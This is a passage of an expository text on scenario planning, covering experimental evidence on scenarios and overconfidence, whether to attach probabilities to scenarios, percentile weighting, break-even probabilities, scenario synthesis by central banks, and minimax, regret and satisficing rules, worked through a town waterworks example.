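Planners often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, but the evidence is mixed. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people past sales figures with optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In 2013, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül studied forecasts given as ranges in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, and again found that people who received scenarios were more confident. These people also changed their initial forecasts less, which helps if those forecasts were good.

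Other researchers got the opposite result. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people who worked through several scenarios became less sure of their estimates and gave wider ranges, although their best guesses were no more accurate. Dale Griffin and colleagues had also found in 1990 that considering alternatives lowered confidence.

Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that confidence in these studies rose when the researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when people wrote their own. A person who has to invent a way for demand to reach 160 units may find it more believable than one described by a consultant. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so this is a good hypothesis rather than a finding. It also concerns only confidence. The students who were late with their assignments had written their own scenarios, and their predictions didn't change.

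Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that scenarios reduce forecasting biases. They suggest that experimenters may have used scenarios that were too short and that the forecasters had no part in writing. That is a fair defence of the method as Shell practised it, with months of research and discussion, but not of the one-paragraph best and worst cases that many managers receive from somebody else.

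### When the probabilities add up to more than one

Scenarios can also make people take too many futures too seriously. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to judge the probabilities of several possible futures for a country, such as Canada staying together or Quebec leaving. The experts then worked through more detailed scenarios leading to those outcomes and judged the probabilities again. Exactly one of the futures had to happen, but after the exercise their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

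Each detailed story reminds people of reasons its outcome could happen, so they raise that outcome's probability without lowering those of the other outcomes enough. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes had made the better forecasts in his main study, but their usually helpful habit of drawing on many ideas seems to have made their judgments worse here.

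In the town, the engineer gives high demand a 25 per cent chance and everything else 75 per cent. A consultant then describes three separate routes to high demand, and the engineer gives 20 per cent to a factory, 10 per cent to a housing boom and 10 per cent to a run of dry summers. If the engineer leaves everything else at 75 per cent, the total is 115 per cent. Dividing each figure by 1.15 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but high demand now has a 35 per cent chance instead of 25, only because the consultant described three routes to high demand and none to low demand.

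The higher figure could still be the better one, if the engineer had forgotten about the housing boom. Probabilities that add up to more than one are inconsistent, but the total doesn't show which of them is wrong. To find out, the engineer would have to describe the routes to low demand in as much detail and then compare both sets with the record of similar towns.

### Experienced planners and real decisions

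Most of these participants were students, so studies of people who plan for a living deserve extra weight. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three field experiments in which practising experts judged investments in transport infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) explains that two to six days before the workshop, before seeing any of the four scenarios, participants first said whether each investment should go ahead. The companies and agencies involved intended to use the results in their own planning.

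Phadnis and colleagues found that the experts thought better of an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they were using, and worse of it if it didn't. Working with several scenarios made them neither more nor less confident overall. Adjusting their opinions this way is better than ignoring the scenarios, as the students did with their worst cases. It also means that whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which projects look attractive. If three of the four scenarios include booming trade, port expansions will probably look good. The experiments measured judgements, and nobody will know for decades whether the changed judgements were better.

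Scenarios may be more useful for choosing an action than for estimating a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and great uncertainty. Some used a computer tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Lempert has long developed and promoted methods of this kind, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result is consistent with the phone experiment, where the right order depended mainly on estimating the next week's demand.

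### Whether organisations that use scenarios do better

Evidence is thinnest on the question managers care about most, which is whether scenario planning improves an organisation's results. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi describe a scenario that persuaded one company to invest in retail locations, but they call empirical evidence of the method's effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". Evidence of its effect on profits is even harder to collect.

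René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum rated how well large companies looked ahead in 2008 and compared the companies' results seven years later. They reported in 2018 that the companies they had judged well prepared were about a third more profitable than the average. But the ratings covered much more than scenarios, including how companies watched for change and acted on what they saw. The other main field evidence comes from the stock analysts who forecast better when they used scenarios. Like the companies, these analysts had chosen their own methods.

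Such comparisons can't establish that scenarios caused the difference. Profitable companies can afford planning departments, and well-run companies may both write scenarios and do many other things right. Success stories also circulate more than failures. Shell's use of scenarios before the 1973 oil crisis is well known in the field, but a company ruined by an event its scenarios missed is unlikely to publish an account of them.

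Good planning may also look bad most of the time. A town that pays 5 to reserve land for a larger waterworks will seem slightly worse run than its neighbour unless demand turns out to be high, which has a one in four chance by the engineer's estimate. Researchers who studied a few towns over a decade without high demand could easily conclude that the reservation was a waste, while those who started just before a boom would conclude that it was an excellent decision. They would need to study many organisations, facing different futures, over long periods.

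A fair test would offer scenario training to a random half of a large group of organisations and follow both halves for years. It would also need to check whether the trained organisations used the method, because Schoemaker and Phadnis report that many organisations fail to use what they learn from scenarios in their decisions. Without that check, if the trained half did no better, researchers couldn't tell whether the method had failed or hadn't been used.

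### A single line, or a line with a range

The newest large experiment, reported in *Anchors aweigh* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), tested what people read into a forecast that shows no alternatives. The researchers first showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. About half the public correctly said that a single line doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, while the other half thought it showed little uncertainty. When asked for the probability that inflation would fall within a certain range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a figure, although the line contained no information about it. A fan chart raised the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points without making the central forecast harder to find, though people rated the chart somewhat harder to understand.

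In a second experiment, members of the public forecast inflation for an imaginary economy and could revise their answers as news arrived. They saw the central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, then learned that the forecast had been wrong, then saw an updated one. The share whose two-year forecasts lay within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast changed at each stage:

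| Stage | Share within half a point |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After learning that it had missed | 65% |
| After seeing the updated forecast | 84% |

At first, people who saw the single line were closer to the bank's forecast by about 0.03 percentage points. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from the bank's two-year forecast, people who had seen the fan chart were closer by about 0.25 points. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to insurance and judge that its benefit justifies the small initial disadvantage. That depends on how often large misses happen. On these figures, a large miss would have to follow about one forecast in eight for the benefit to equal the disadvantage. Averaged over every kind of miss, the two groups hardly differed, and the updated forecast removed most of the fan chart's advantage.

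Showing a range is easier to justify if the aim is to inform people rather than to make them agree with the bank. When the researchers asked people for bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value", most gave a range narrower than the one that had held the middle half of past outcomes. A fan chart covering 90 per cent of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle-half range, but the average range was still much too narrow. A chart covering 70 per cent had no clear effect on the ranges people gave straight after seeing it.

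An earlier laboratory experiment, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, found that participants who saw the spread made larger forecast errors, were less sure of their own forecasts and trusted the bank's projections less than those who saw a single line. The larger errors are a real drawback, but being less sure is a drawback only for people who were not overconfident to begin with, and most people are overconfident.

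McMahon and colleagues left scenarios out of this version of their study. Central banks are adding scenarios to their fan charts, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a review by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). There is little experimental evidence on how the public reads these scenarios.

### How to present the cases

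The best-supported choice is to set the central estimate from the record before anyone reads a story. The town's engineer would show the council how demand grew in similar towns, give the resulting figure with a range, and only then introduce the factory scenario. The pessimistic case will look most convincing after a dry summer, so if the last summer was dry, the engineer should point out that one summer is weak evidence about the next ten years.

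The report should give a wide range, such as 80 or 90 per cent, both in numbers and on the chart. Adjectives are a poor substitute for numbers, since "slightly higher" and "even higher" demand led to much the same forecasts in the phone experiment. If the council consults several experts, it should ask each for a range as well as a best guess. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely and that their errors appear to have very fat tails. If so, averaging the forecasts may not produce a stable answer.

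The evidence for having councillors write the best and worst cases themselves is weaker, but doing so may make them less overconfident and takes only an afternoon. To avoid the contrast effect, different people should draft the optimistic and pessimistic figures before comparing them. Both cases should be equally detailed.

The person who will build the plant shouldn't be the only one to estimate when it will open. An engineer from another town will take the pessimistic case more seriously, but may give it too much weight if it is the only case they see. Showing the outsider both the optimistic and pessimistic cases, along with the completion dates of similar plants, seems the obvious remedy. Newby-Clark and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave each outsider only one scenario.

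## Whether to give the scenarios probabilities

The engineer gave the town's three cases tentative probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. One councillor might want these deleted as guesswork, while another might reply that nobody can work out an average cost without them. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) gives a history of the practice and shows that professional forecasters are divided too. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank, write scenarios without probabilities. Staff at the New York Fed, one of the central bank's regional banks, gave each scenario a weight and combined the scenarios into one distribution. Commercial forecasters often publish weights because their clients want a single number that takes account of risk.

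### The case for leaving them out

Planners in the Shell tradition leave out probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, advised against them because managers would be tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously. A councillor who sees "50 per cent" beside the town's central case may ignore the other two, even though that figure means there is an even chance that one of them will be closer to what happens.

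The best-known dispute is about climate. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Climate scientists used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century, again without giving probabilities. The top of the previous range had been only 3.5°C, so many people wanted to know how seriously to take the new upper figure.

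The IPCC (2007) later summarised the authors' reasons for not assigning probabilities. They thought it especially hard to put reliable odds on social and economic trends after 2050. They also agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year forecast was accepted and documented widely enough to pass the panel's review. That is a reason for an official body not to give probabilities, but a town council can still make a rough judgement of how likely each scenario is over the next ten years.

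Another objection is that probabilities can imply false precision. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warn in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even when it only summarises somebody's assumptions. The Bank of Canada was worried about precision in April 2025, when nobody knew what US trade policy would be, and published two scenarios with no relative probabilities and no baseline.

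A scenario's probability may also depend on what its readers do. Wheatcroft and colleagues note that governments can influence which emissions scenario comes true, so a probability would partly be a forecast of what the readers themselves will do. The town faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because a food company is more likely to build a factory there if the council has already built a large waterworks.

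### The odds readers supply for themselves

The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought the IPCC was wrong not to give its scenarios probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that the world had to assess how likely dangerous climate change was before it could combat it. He expected that, without probabilities from experts, people would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

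Later events mostly support Schneider's view of how readers behave. Many researchers treated RCP8.5 as the expected future, although its developers had given it no probability. National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, also declined to assign probabilities to its energy scenarios, but its outlook manager said in 2014 that "we like to believe each scenario is equally plausible". Wheatcroft and colleagues note that readers could take this to mean that no scenario is more likely than another.

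An extreme case is especially easy to misread. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the example of a coastal study that includes a five-metre rise in sea level from the loss of an ice sheet. Readers may think this outcome likelier than it is because it is vivid, or because they assume that anything improbable would have been left out. People who write scenarios do use likelihood to choose them, and when they drop one for being too unlikely, readers would be better off seeing that judgement.

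Other researchers did assign probabilities to the IPCC's warming range. John Reilly and colleagues estimated 90 per cent limits of 1.1 and 4.5°C, while Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper used different methods and got 1.7 and 4.9°C. Both results suggest that the top of the IPCC's range, 5.8°C, was extreme, which a reader planning sea defences would have wanted to know. Both groups had to make assumptions about emissions that nobody could check, so their rough agreement doesn't prove them right.

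In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued instead that detailed storylines without probabilities make people overconfident. Each added detail makes a story seem more probable to most readers and makes it harder for them to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. Adding probabilities doesn't automatically fix this. After working through detailed scenarios, Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

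In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using scenarios to find questions that forecasters can answer. For the town's high-demand scenario, one such question is whether a food company will apply for planning permission by the end of next year. Forecasters give each question a probability, and the council can later check how well they did. The scenario itself needs no probability at first. It is difficult to turn these answers into an estimate of demand in ten years, because a company can apply for permission and never build.

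Schneider's argument is a good reason not to leave readers to guess the probabilities, but it doesn't show that experts can judge them for 2100. For a ten-year decision with twenty comparable towns to learn from, it seems better to give rough probabilities and explain where they came from.

### One path among countless others

A planner who gives probabilities still has to say what they refer to. In the town's pessimistic story, a factory opens in the fourth year, a run of dry summers follows and demand reaches 160 units. Suppose the factory has a 20 per cent chance of opening, a 20 per cent chance of doing so in the fourth year if it opens, and a 25 per cent chance of being followed by dry summers if it opens then. The probability of the whole story is then 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1 per cent. Specifying the month of the opening and the name of the company as well would bring it close to zero.

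High demand may still be likely, because the factory could open in another year or the town could grow for a different reason. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme pointed out in 2004 that a single scenario has an infinitesimal probability, because there are infinitely many possible futures, but that people can judge whether one group of similar scenarios is more likely than another.

The engineer should therefore attach the probabilities to ranges of demand:

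| Case | Range it stands for (units) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (80) | below 90 | 25% |
| Central (100) | 90 to 130 | 50% |
| Pessimistic (160) | above 130 | 25% |

The ranges don't overlap and leave nothing out, so their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. In ten years, anyone can check which range demand fell into. The boundaries here are halfway between neighbouring cases, which is convenient but arbitrary. If the cases are used to calculate average demand, each should be close to the mean demand within its range. If demand above 130 would usually be about 140, then 160 is too high to represent that range.

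Scenarios built from stories are harder to define without overlaps or gaps. A set made up of "a factory opens" and "a housing boom" has an overlap, because both could happen, and a gap, because neither might. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest adding a "something else" scenario with its own probability. This closes the gap, but nobody can calculate a cost for "something else" without deciding what it contains.

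### Weighting by percentiles

If the three cases are percentiles of a distribution, the planner can use standard weights. Oil companies have long given the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles weights of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. Decision analysts also use the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with weights of 18.5, 63 and 18.5 per cent.

The outer weights are more than 10 and 5 per cent because each outer case, like the council's pessimistic one, also represents some less extreme outcomes. The weights are chosen so that the three points have nearly the same mean and spread as the full distribution. For a bell curve, either set gives the exact mean and a variance within 2 per cent of the true one. Weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would make the variance 18 per cent too low.

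If the town's cases of 80, 100 and 160 units are its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, mean demand is

0.30 × 80 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.30 × 160 = 112

which is close to the 110 that the engineer's own probabilities give. If the same three figures are instead the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the mean is 107.4. The planner therefore has to know which percentiles the cases represent. The weights don't apply to a "reasonable worst case", which has no fixed percentile, or to a central case that is the mode rather than the median.

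Both sets of weights are also less accurate when the distribution has a long tail, because they don't reflect how far outcomes extend beyond the outer percentiles. For a lognormal distribution whose 90th percentile is 3.6 times its median, the 30-40-30 weights give a mean that is 5 per cent too low. If the 90th percentile is nearly seven times the median, the mean is 19 per cent too low with those weights and 8 per cent too low with the weights for the 5th and 95th percentiles. For IT projects, where a few enormous overruns account for much of the average cost, a planner should calculate the mean from the full record.

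The weights can fail badly when demand depends on a single event. Suppose demand will be 160 units if the factory opens and 100 if it doesn't.

| Chance that the factory opens | True mean demand | 90th percentile | Mean from 30-40-30 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 105.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 11% | 106.6 | 160 | 118 |
| 25% | 115.0 | 160 | 118 |

When the factory's probability rises from 9 to 11 per cent, the estimated mean changes by 18 units, while the true mean changes by about 1. Here the engineer should weight the two outcomes by the probability of the factory itself.

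Finally, the outer cases may not sit at the percentiles their author intended. The experts who aimed for 80 per cent ranges captured the truth only 52 per cent of the time. Assuming a bell curve, their outer cases were at roughly the 24th and 76th percentiles. Giving those cases 30 per cent each produces a standard deviation only a little over half the true one. The planner should correct the ranges before applying weights.

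### Ranges of probability

A council that can't agree on a 25 per cent chance of high demand may still agree that the chance is between 15 and 30 per cent. It can compare plants at both ends of that range. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only sizes are 100 and 160 units and that high demand is exactly 160. The larger plant costs 160 whatever happens. The smaller one costs 100, plus 180 for the shortage if demand is high, so its average cost is between 127 and 154. The smaller plant is cheaper on average throughout the range, so the council doesn't need to settle on one figure.

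With a range of 20 to 45 per cent, the smaller plant's average cost runs from 136 to 181, so neither plant is always better. The IPCC describes two families of rules for such cases. One still gives every option a single score. For example, a cautious council could judge each plant by its highest average cost within the range, which would favour the larger plant at 160 over the smaller at 181. The other family leaves some options unranked. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly, but the council still has to choose which plant to build.

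Some planners state only which way the risks lean. The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) warns that its projections don't reflect the full distribution of risks, but judges strong inflationary pressure to be a greater risk than weak pressure. Taylor has suggested publishing "probabilistic guidance" with the scenarios. A committee can agree more easily on the direction of the risks than on probabilities, but knowing the direction is often not enough to make a decision. The town's councillors could all think high demand likelier than low demand and still disagree about whether its chance is 20 or 40 per cent.

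### Break-even probabilities

Instead of asking how likely high demand is, the engineer can work out how likely it would have to be to change the choice. If *h* is the chance of high demand, the two plants cost the same on average when

100 + 180*h* = 160

so *h* is one third. The larger plant is the better of the two only if the chance exceeds that. An engineer who says 25 per cent and a sceptic who says 5 per cent disagree widely about the future, but both should prefer the smaller plant. A councillor who says 40 per cent should prefer the larger one, and the council now knows what the argument is about.

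The one-third figure is the cost of building the larger plant's 60 extra units, which is 60, divided by the 180 they save when demand is high. If a unit of shortage cost 4 instead of 3, the break-even chance would fall to 25 per cent, which is the engineer's own estimate. At a cost of 2, it would rise to 50 per cent. Councillors who disagree about how bad a shortage would be therefore need to discuss that as well as the chance of high demand.

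The break-even chance also depends on the range of demand that "high demand" stands for. If the high-demand futures are spread evenly from 120 to 160 units, the smaller plant is short by 40 units on average, and the break-even chance rises from one third to one half. The calculation also treats an extra 1 on the bill as equally bad whether the bill is 100 or 280. A town that couldn't pay 280 might sensibly build the larger plant even if the chance of high demand were below break-even.

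Break-even probabilities also help when the decision influences the odds. The larger plant costs 160 whether or not the factory comes, so the council needs to estimate only the chance of high demand if it builds the smaller plant. The larger plant might attract the factory. This doesn't affect the cost comparison, but the council may want to count the jobs the factory would bring.

Lempert and colleagues recommend much the same approach for climate policy. They start with a proposed strategy and ask how likely severe climate damage and a highly variable climate must be to justify switching to another. Because two probabilities are uncertain, the answer is a boundary on a chart rather than a single figure. Policymakers need to judge only which side of the boundary the probabilities fall on.

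This approach is still subjective, as Lempert and colleagues admit, because the analyst chooses the models, the range of futures and the strategies to compare. They also say that ordinary forecasting may be more useful when the science sets clear limits on the problem or when there are few ways to hedge. A chart of break-even values is hard to read with more than two or three uncertain probabilities. For choices like the town's, though, making the chart takes a few minutes and should come before any long argument about the odds.

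### Testing whether the scenarios add up

An organisation may have scenarios without probabilities and a probability distribution that doesn't explain how the outcomes would come about. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, proposed a way to compare the two. Their method, scenario synthesis, finds the weighted mixture of scenarios that most closely matches the distribution. If even that mixture is a poor match, the set probably lacks a scenario.

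The distribution, called the reference, might come from a survey or a statistical model. Each scenario also needs a spread of outcomes around its central path. If its authors gave only the path, the analyst can adjust the baseline's distribution to fit it. The mixture is

*f*(*y*) = *α*₀*p*₀(*y*) + *α*₁*p*₁(*y*) + *α*₂*p*₂(*y*) + …

where *y* is the outcome, each *p* is the distribution for one scenario, and the weights *α* add up to one. To measure the match, imagine that someone tosses a coin and draws a number from the reference *p* or the mixture *f*. An observer who knows both curves sees the number and judges how likely it is to have come from each. The score is the average probability the observer gives to the wrong source:

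∫ *f*(*y*)*p*(*y*) / (*f*(*y*) + *p*(*y*)) d*y*

It is 0.5 if the two curves are identical, because the observer can only guess, and close to zero if they hardly overlap. A computer finds the weights that maximize the score, with a small penalty that keeps any weight from falling to zero. The 2025 version also includes an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide spread. A large weight on the backstop is a warning that the real scenarios have missed something.

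For the town, the reference could be demand growth in the twenty comparable towns. If three of them had grown at rates that would put the town's demand near 220 units, no mixture of scenarios centred on 80, 100 and 160 would match the record well, and the engineer would need a higher case.

The 2026 paper on monetary policy tested the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, when the Great Recession began, against two probability distributions available at the time. One, from New York Fed staff, implied a 25 per cent chance that the economy would shrink over 2008. The other, from a survey of professional forecasters, implied a 7 per cent chance.

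| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interest rates as markets expected | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

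Even the best mixture matched the New York Fed's distribution poorly, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.40 for the baseline alone, because no scenario was bad enough. The poor match was a useful warning, since the recession turned out worse than the credit crunch scenario. The calculation was made almost twenty years later, but the scenarios and both sets of odds were already on paper in 2007.

It would be a mistake to read the weights as probabilities. The housing scenario got a weight of 0.01 because its growth figure was too close to the baseline's to improve the match, not because a housing slump was unlikely. Several weights are identical because Adrian and colleagues capped each scenario's weight at the baseline's, and those scenarios reached the cap. Few real sets of scenarios meet the conditions for the weights to be true probabilities: every scenario and the reference must come from the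 same model, and the scenarios' assumptions must cover every possibility without overlapping.

The weights also depend on which outcomes are tested. For December 2018, a scenario of weak growth abroad had a weight of 0.17 when the test covered only economic growth and 0.38 when it covered inflation too. Adrian and colleagues also changed their assessment of the whole set. In 2025 they thought the 2018 scenarios lacked a severe downside case, but in 2026 they found that the set covered the risks to growth well. Both papers used the same New York Fed reference but drew the baseline's distribution differently, which may explain part of the change.

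In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank of England staff (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the three scenarios of April 2026. They used the odds that British firms gave in a survey for inflation a year ahead as their reference. Scenario B (the middle one) received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C (severe) a third, and A (mild) almost none. The mixture covered 99 per cent of the risks in the parts of the distribution they tested, compared with 87 to 89 per cent without scenario C.

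This is good evidence that the Bank needed scenario C. Brignone and colleagues conclude that it needed all three, but A's weight was near zero, which suggests that dropping it would have made little difference to the match for inflation. They also tested nothing beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't cover the top or bottom tenth, where a planner would most like to know whether the worst case is bad enough.

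Scenario synthesis also needs a believable reference. If the Federal Reserve had relied on the survey in 2007, the weights would have made the credit crunch look almost irrelevant. Adrian and colleagues recommend repeating the test with every reference that policymakers take seriously and reporting how much the weights vary. The method can't be used when nobody can supply such a reference, as with emissions in 2100, but a planner can still calculate a break-even probability.

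## Choosing actions that hold up across the cases

The council has four options. It can build a permanent plant of 80, 100 or 160 units, or build 100 units beside a reserved site and add 60 more if demand is high. The table uses the engineer's probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent and assumes that the town always expands the plant in time and never by mistake, which favours the reserved site.

| Option | Low demand (80) | Central demand (100) | High demand (160) | Expected cost | Worst cost | Greatest regret |
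|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 80 | 80 | 140 | 320 | 170 | 320 | 160 |
| Build 100 | 100 | 100 | 280 | 145 | 280 | 120 |
| Build 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Build 100 and reserve the site | 105 | 105 | 177 | 123 | 177 | 25 |

An option's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest option for the demand that occurred. For the reserved site, regret is 25 if demand is low, 5 if it is central and 17 if it is high.

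Reserving the site gives the lowest expected cost and the smallest maximum regret, while building 160 units gives the lowest worst-case cost. Reserving the site is never the cheapest choice in hindsight, but its cost is always close to the lowest, which makes it robust. It also costs 22 less on average than the best of the three permanent plants. A council should therefore check whether it has missed an option before arguing about which decision rule to use.

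### The worst-case rule

Under the worst-case rule, also known as minimax, the planner picks the option whose highest possible cost is lowest. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can be expensive. By building 160 units instead of reserving the site, the town saves 17 if demand is high and loses 55 if it isn't. On average, that saves money only if high demand is more than 76 per cent likely. The rule makes more sense if a bill of 177 would bankrupt the town and one of 160 would not.

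The result also depends on where the engineer sets the worst case. Suppose the council can build a plant of any size. In the worst case, each extra unit of capacity costs 1 and avoids a shortage that costs 3, so the council will always build exactly enough for that case, and the engineer in effect chooses the plant's size. If the engineer sets the worst case at 130 units, the town gets a plant of 130, and if the engineer sets it at 200, the town gets a plant of 200.

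Another weakness, which Zachary (2016) describes in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, is that one scenario that is terrible whatever the planner does can settle the choice, even if it is unlikely and the options hardly differ in it. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which an earthquake wrecks any plant. Every option costs 500 in that scenario, except the 80-unit plant, which costs 495 because there is less to rebuild. The worst-case rule now favours the 80-unit plant because it saves 5 after an earthquake, even though it has the highest expected cost in the table.

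### Regret and the menu of options

The earthquake doesn't change the choice of a council that minimises its greatest regret. Most of the 500 is unavoidable whichever option the council picks, so the regret in that scenario is at most 5 and the reserved site still comes out best. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the greatest regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so the regret rule did nearly as well without using probabilities. It would do less well if one scenario were much rarer than the other.

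The main objection to the regret rule is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the site isn't for sale, so the council must choose among the three permanent plants. The 160-unit plant has the lowest maximum regret. Then a neighbouring town offers a contract to supply all the water for 30 if demand is low, 100 if it is central and 350 if it is high.

| Option | Greatest regret before the offer | Greatest regret after the offer |
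|---|---|---|
| Build 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Build 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Build 160 | 80 | 130 |
| Neighbour's contract | – | 190 |

The council rejects the contract because it has the greatest regret of all the options. But considering the contract still changes the council's choice from 160 units to 100, even though neither plant has changed. The contract would have been so cheap at low demand that building 160 units looks worse by comparison.

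A builder who wanted the 100-unit job could exploit this by getting the neighbour to make the offer. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can do the same for any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario. They also show that, with three or more options, any continuous rule based on regret either depends on the menu in this way or amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of odds.

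Defenders of the regret rule can reply that it is internally consistent. The economist Jörg Stoye has listed eight axioms that together imply the rule, including weaker versions of the requirement that unchosen options shouldn't matter. A partial remedy is to measure each option against the median option in a scenario instead of the best one. Extreme offers affect a median less, and the proof about decoys no longer applies. The regret rule seems acceptable when one body draws up the whole list of options before calculating anything, but it is a poor way to choose among bids from rival firms.

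### When two scenarios settle everything

Adding scenarios to make an analysis look balanced, as planners who avoid probabilities often do, may achieve less than they expect. Zachary proves that if the planner is choosing a single quantity, such as the size of a plant, and the cost curves are convex, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer under either the worst-case or the regret rule. The others have no effect unless they become extreme enough to replace one of the two.

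The town shows why. If it can build any permanent size *x* between 80 and 160, it regrets *x* − 80 when demand is low, because that much capacity stands idle. When demand is high, each missing unit costs 3 but saved 1 in construction, so the regret is 2(160 − *x*). The greatest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

*x* − 80 = 2(160 − *x*), so *x* = 133⅓

The calculation doesn't use the central case. If the engineer moved it from 100 units to 90 or 120, the council would still build about 133, even though the engineer thinks central demand is as likely as the other two cases combined. Under the engineer's odds, a plant of that size costs 153 on average, compared with 145 for a plant of 100 units.

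In 2015 National Grid used the regret rule to advise the British government on how much power-station capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios and variants, counted each megawatt of capacity as costing £49,000 a year and valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000. Zachary calculates that the rule gives 47.8 gigawatts, but National Grid recommended 47.9 because it had to choose a figure that matched one of its scenarios. The result depended on only two of the 19, both relatively minor variants, one with low demand and the other with cold weather.

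In this case the rule did no visible harm. Minimising expected cost with equal odds on all 19 scenarios leads to 48.0 gigawatts, and doing so with only the five main scenarios leads to 47.7. The answers are close because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced and their regret curves had nearly the same shape. A planner can't rely on either condition, so anyone who uses the rule should identify the two deciding scenarios and examine them most closely.

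Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for planners who can't agree on odds but can agree that some scenarios are less likely than others. They score each option by its highest average cost under any odds that fit this ranking. Suppose the councillors agree only that high demand is no more likely than central demand. The least favourable odds for the reserved site are then even chances of central and high demand, which give an average cost of 141. The 160-unit plant still costs 160, so a cautious council would switch from the largest plant to the reserved site.

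Comparing expected costs avoids these particular faults but requires a probability for each case. Rough probabilities are enough here. If low demand is no more likely than central demand, the reserved site has the lowest expected cost for any chance of high demand between about 5 and 76 per cent, and few councillors would put the chance outside that range.

### Good enough in every case

A council may care less about finding the best option than about avoiding an unacceptable result. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing an option that is good enough "satisficing". In the strictest form of satisficing, the planner sets a threshold and keeps every option that meets it in every case. If the town can borrow at most 200, the 160-unit plant and the reserved site both pass, while the 80-unit and 100-unit plants fail in the high-demand case. The council can then choose between the remaining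 two on other grounds, such as expected cost or land use.

This is easy to explain and works with several goals at once. The council could require a bill of no more than 200, no more than a week of hosepipe bans a year and enough flow left in the river for fish, without putting a price on the fish. But the thresholds are hard to choose. At a limit of 170 only the 160-unit plant passes, and at 150 nothing does.

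When there are many futures, few plans meet the threshold in all of them, so analysts often calculate the share of futures in which each plan does. This share doesn't show how badly a plan misses. If the town's limit were 100, the plain 100-unit plant would meet it in two of the three cases and the reserved site in none, although the site would miss by only 5 in two cases and the plant would miss by 180 in the third. A planner who reports these shares should also report the size of the worst misses.

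### Robust decision making, step by step

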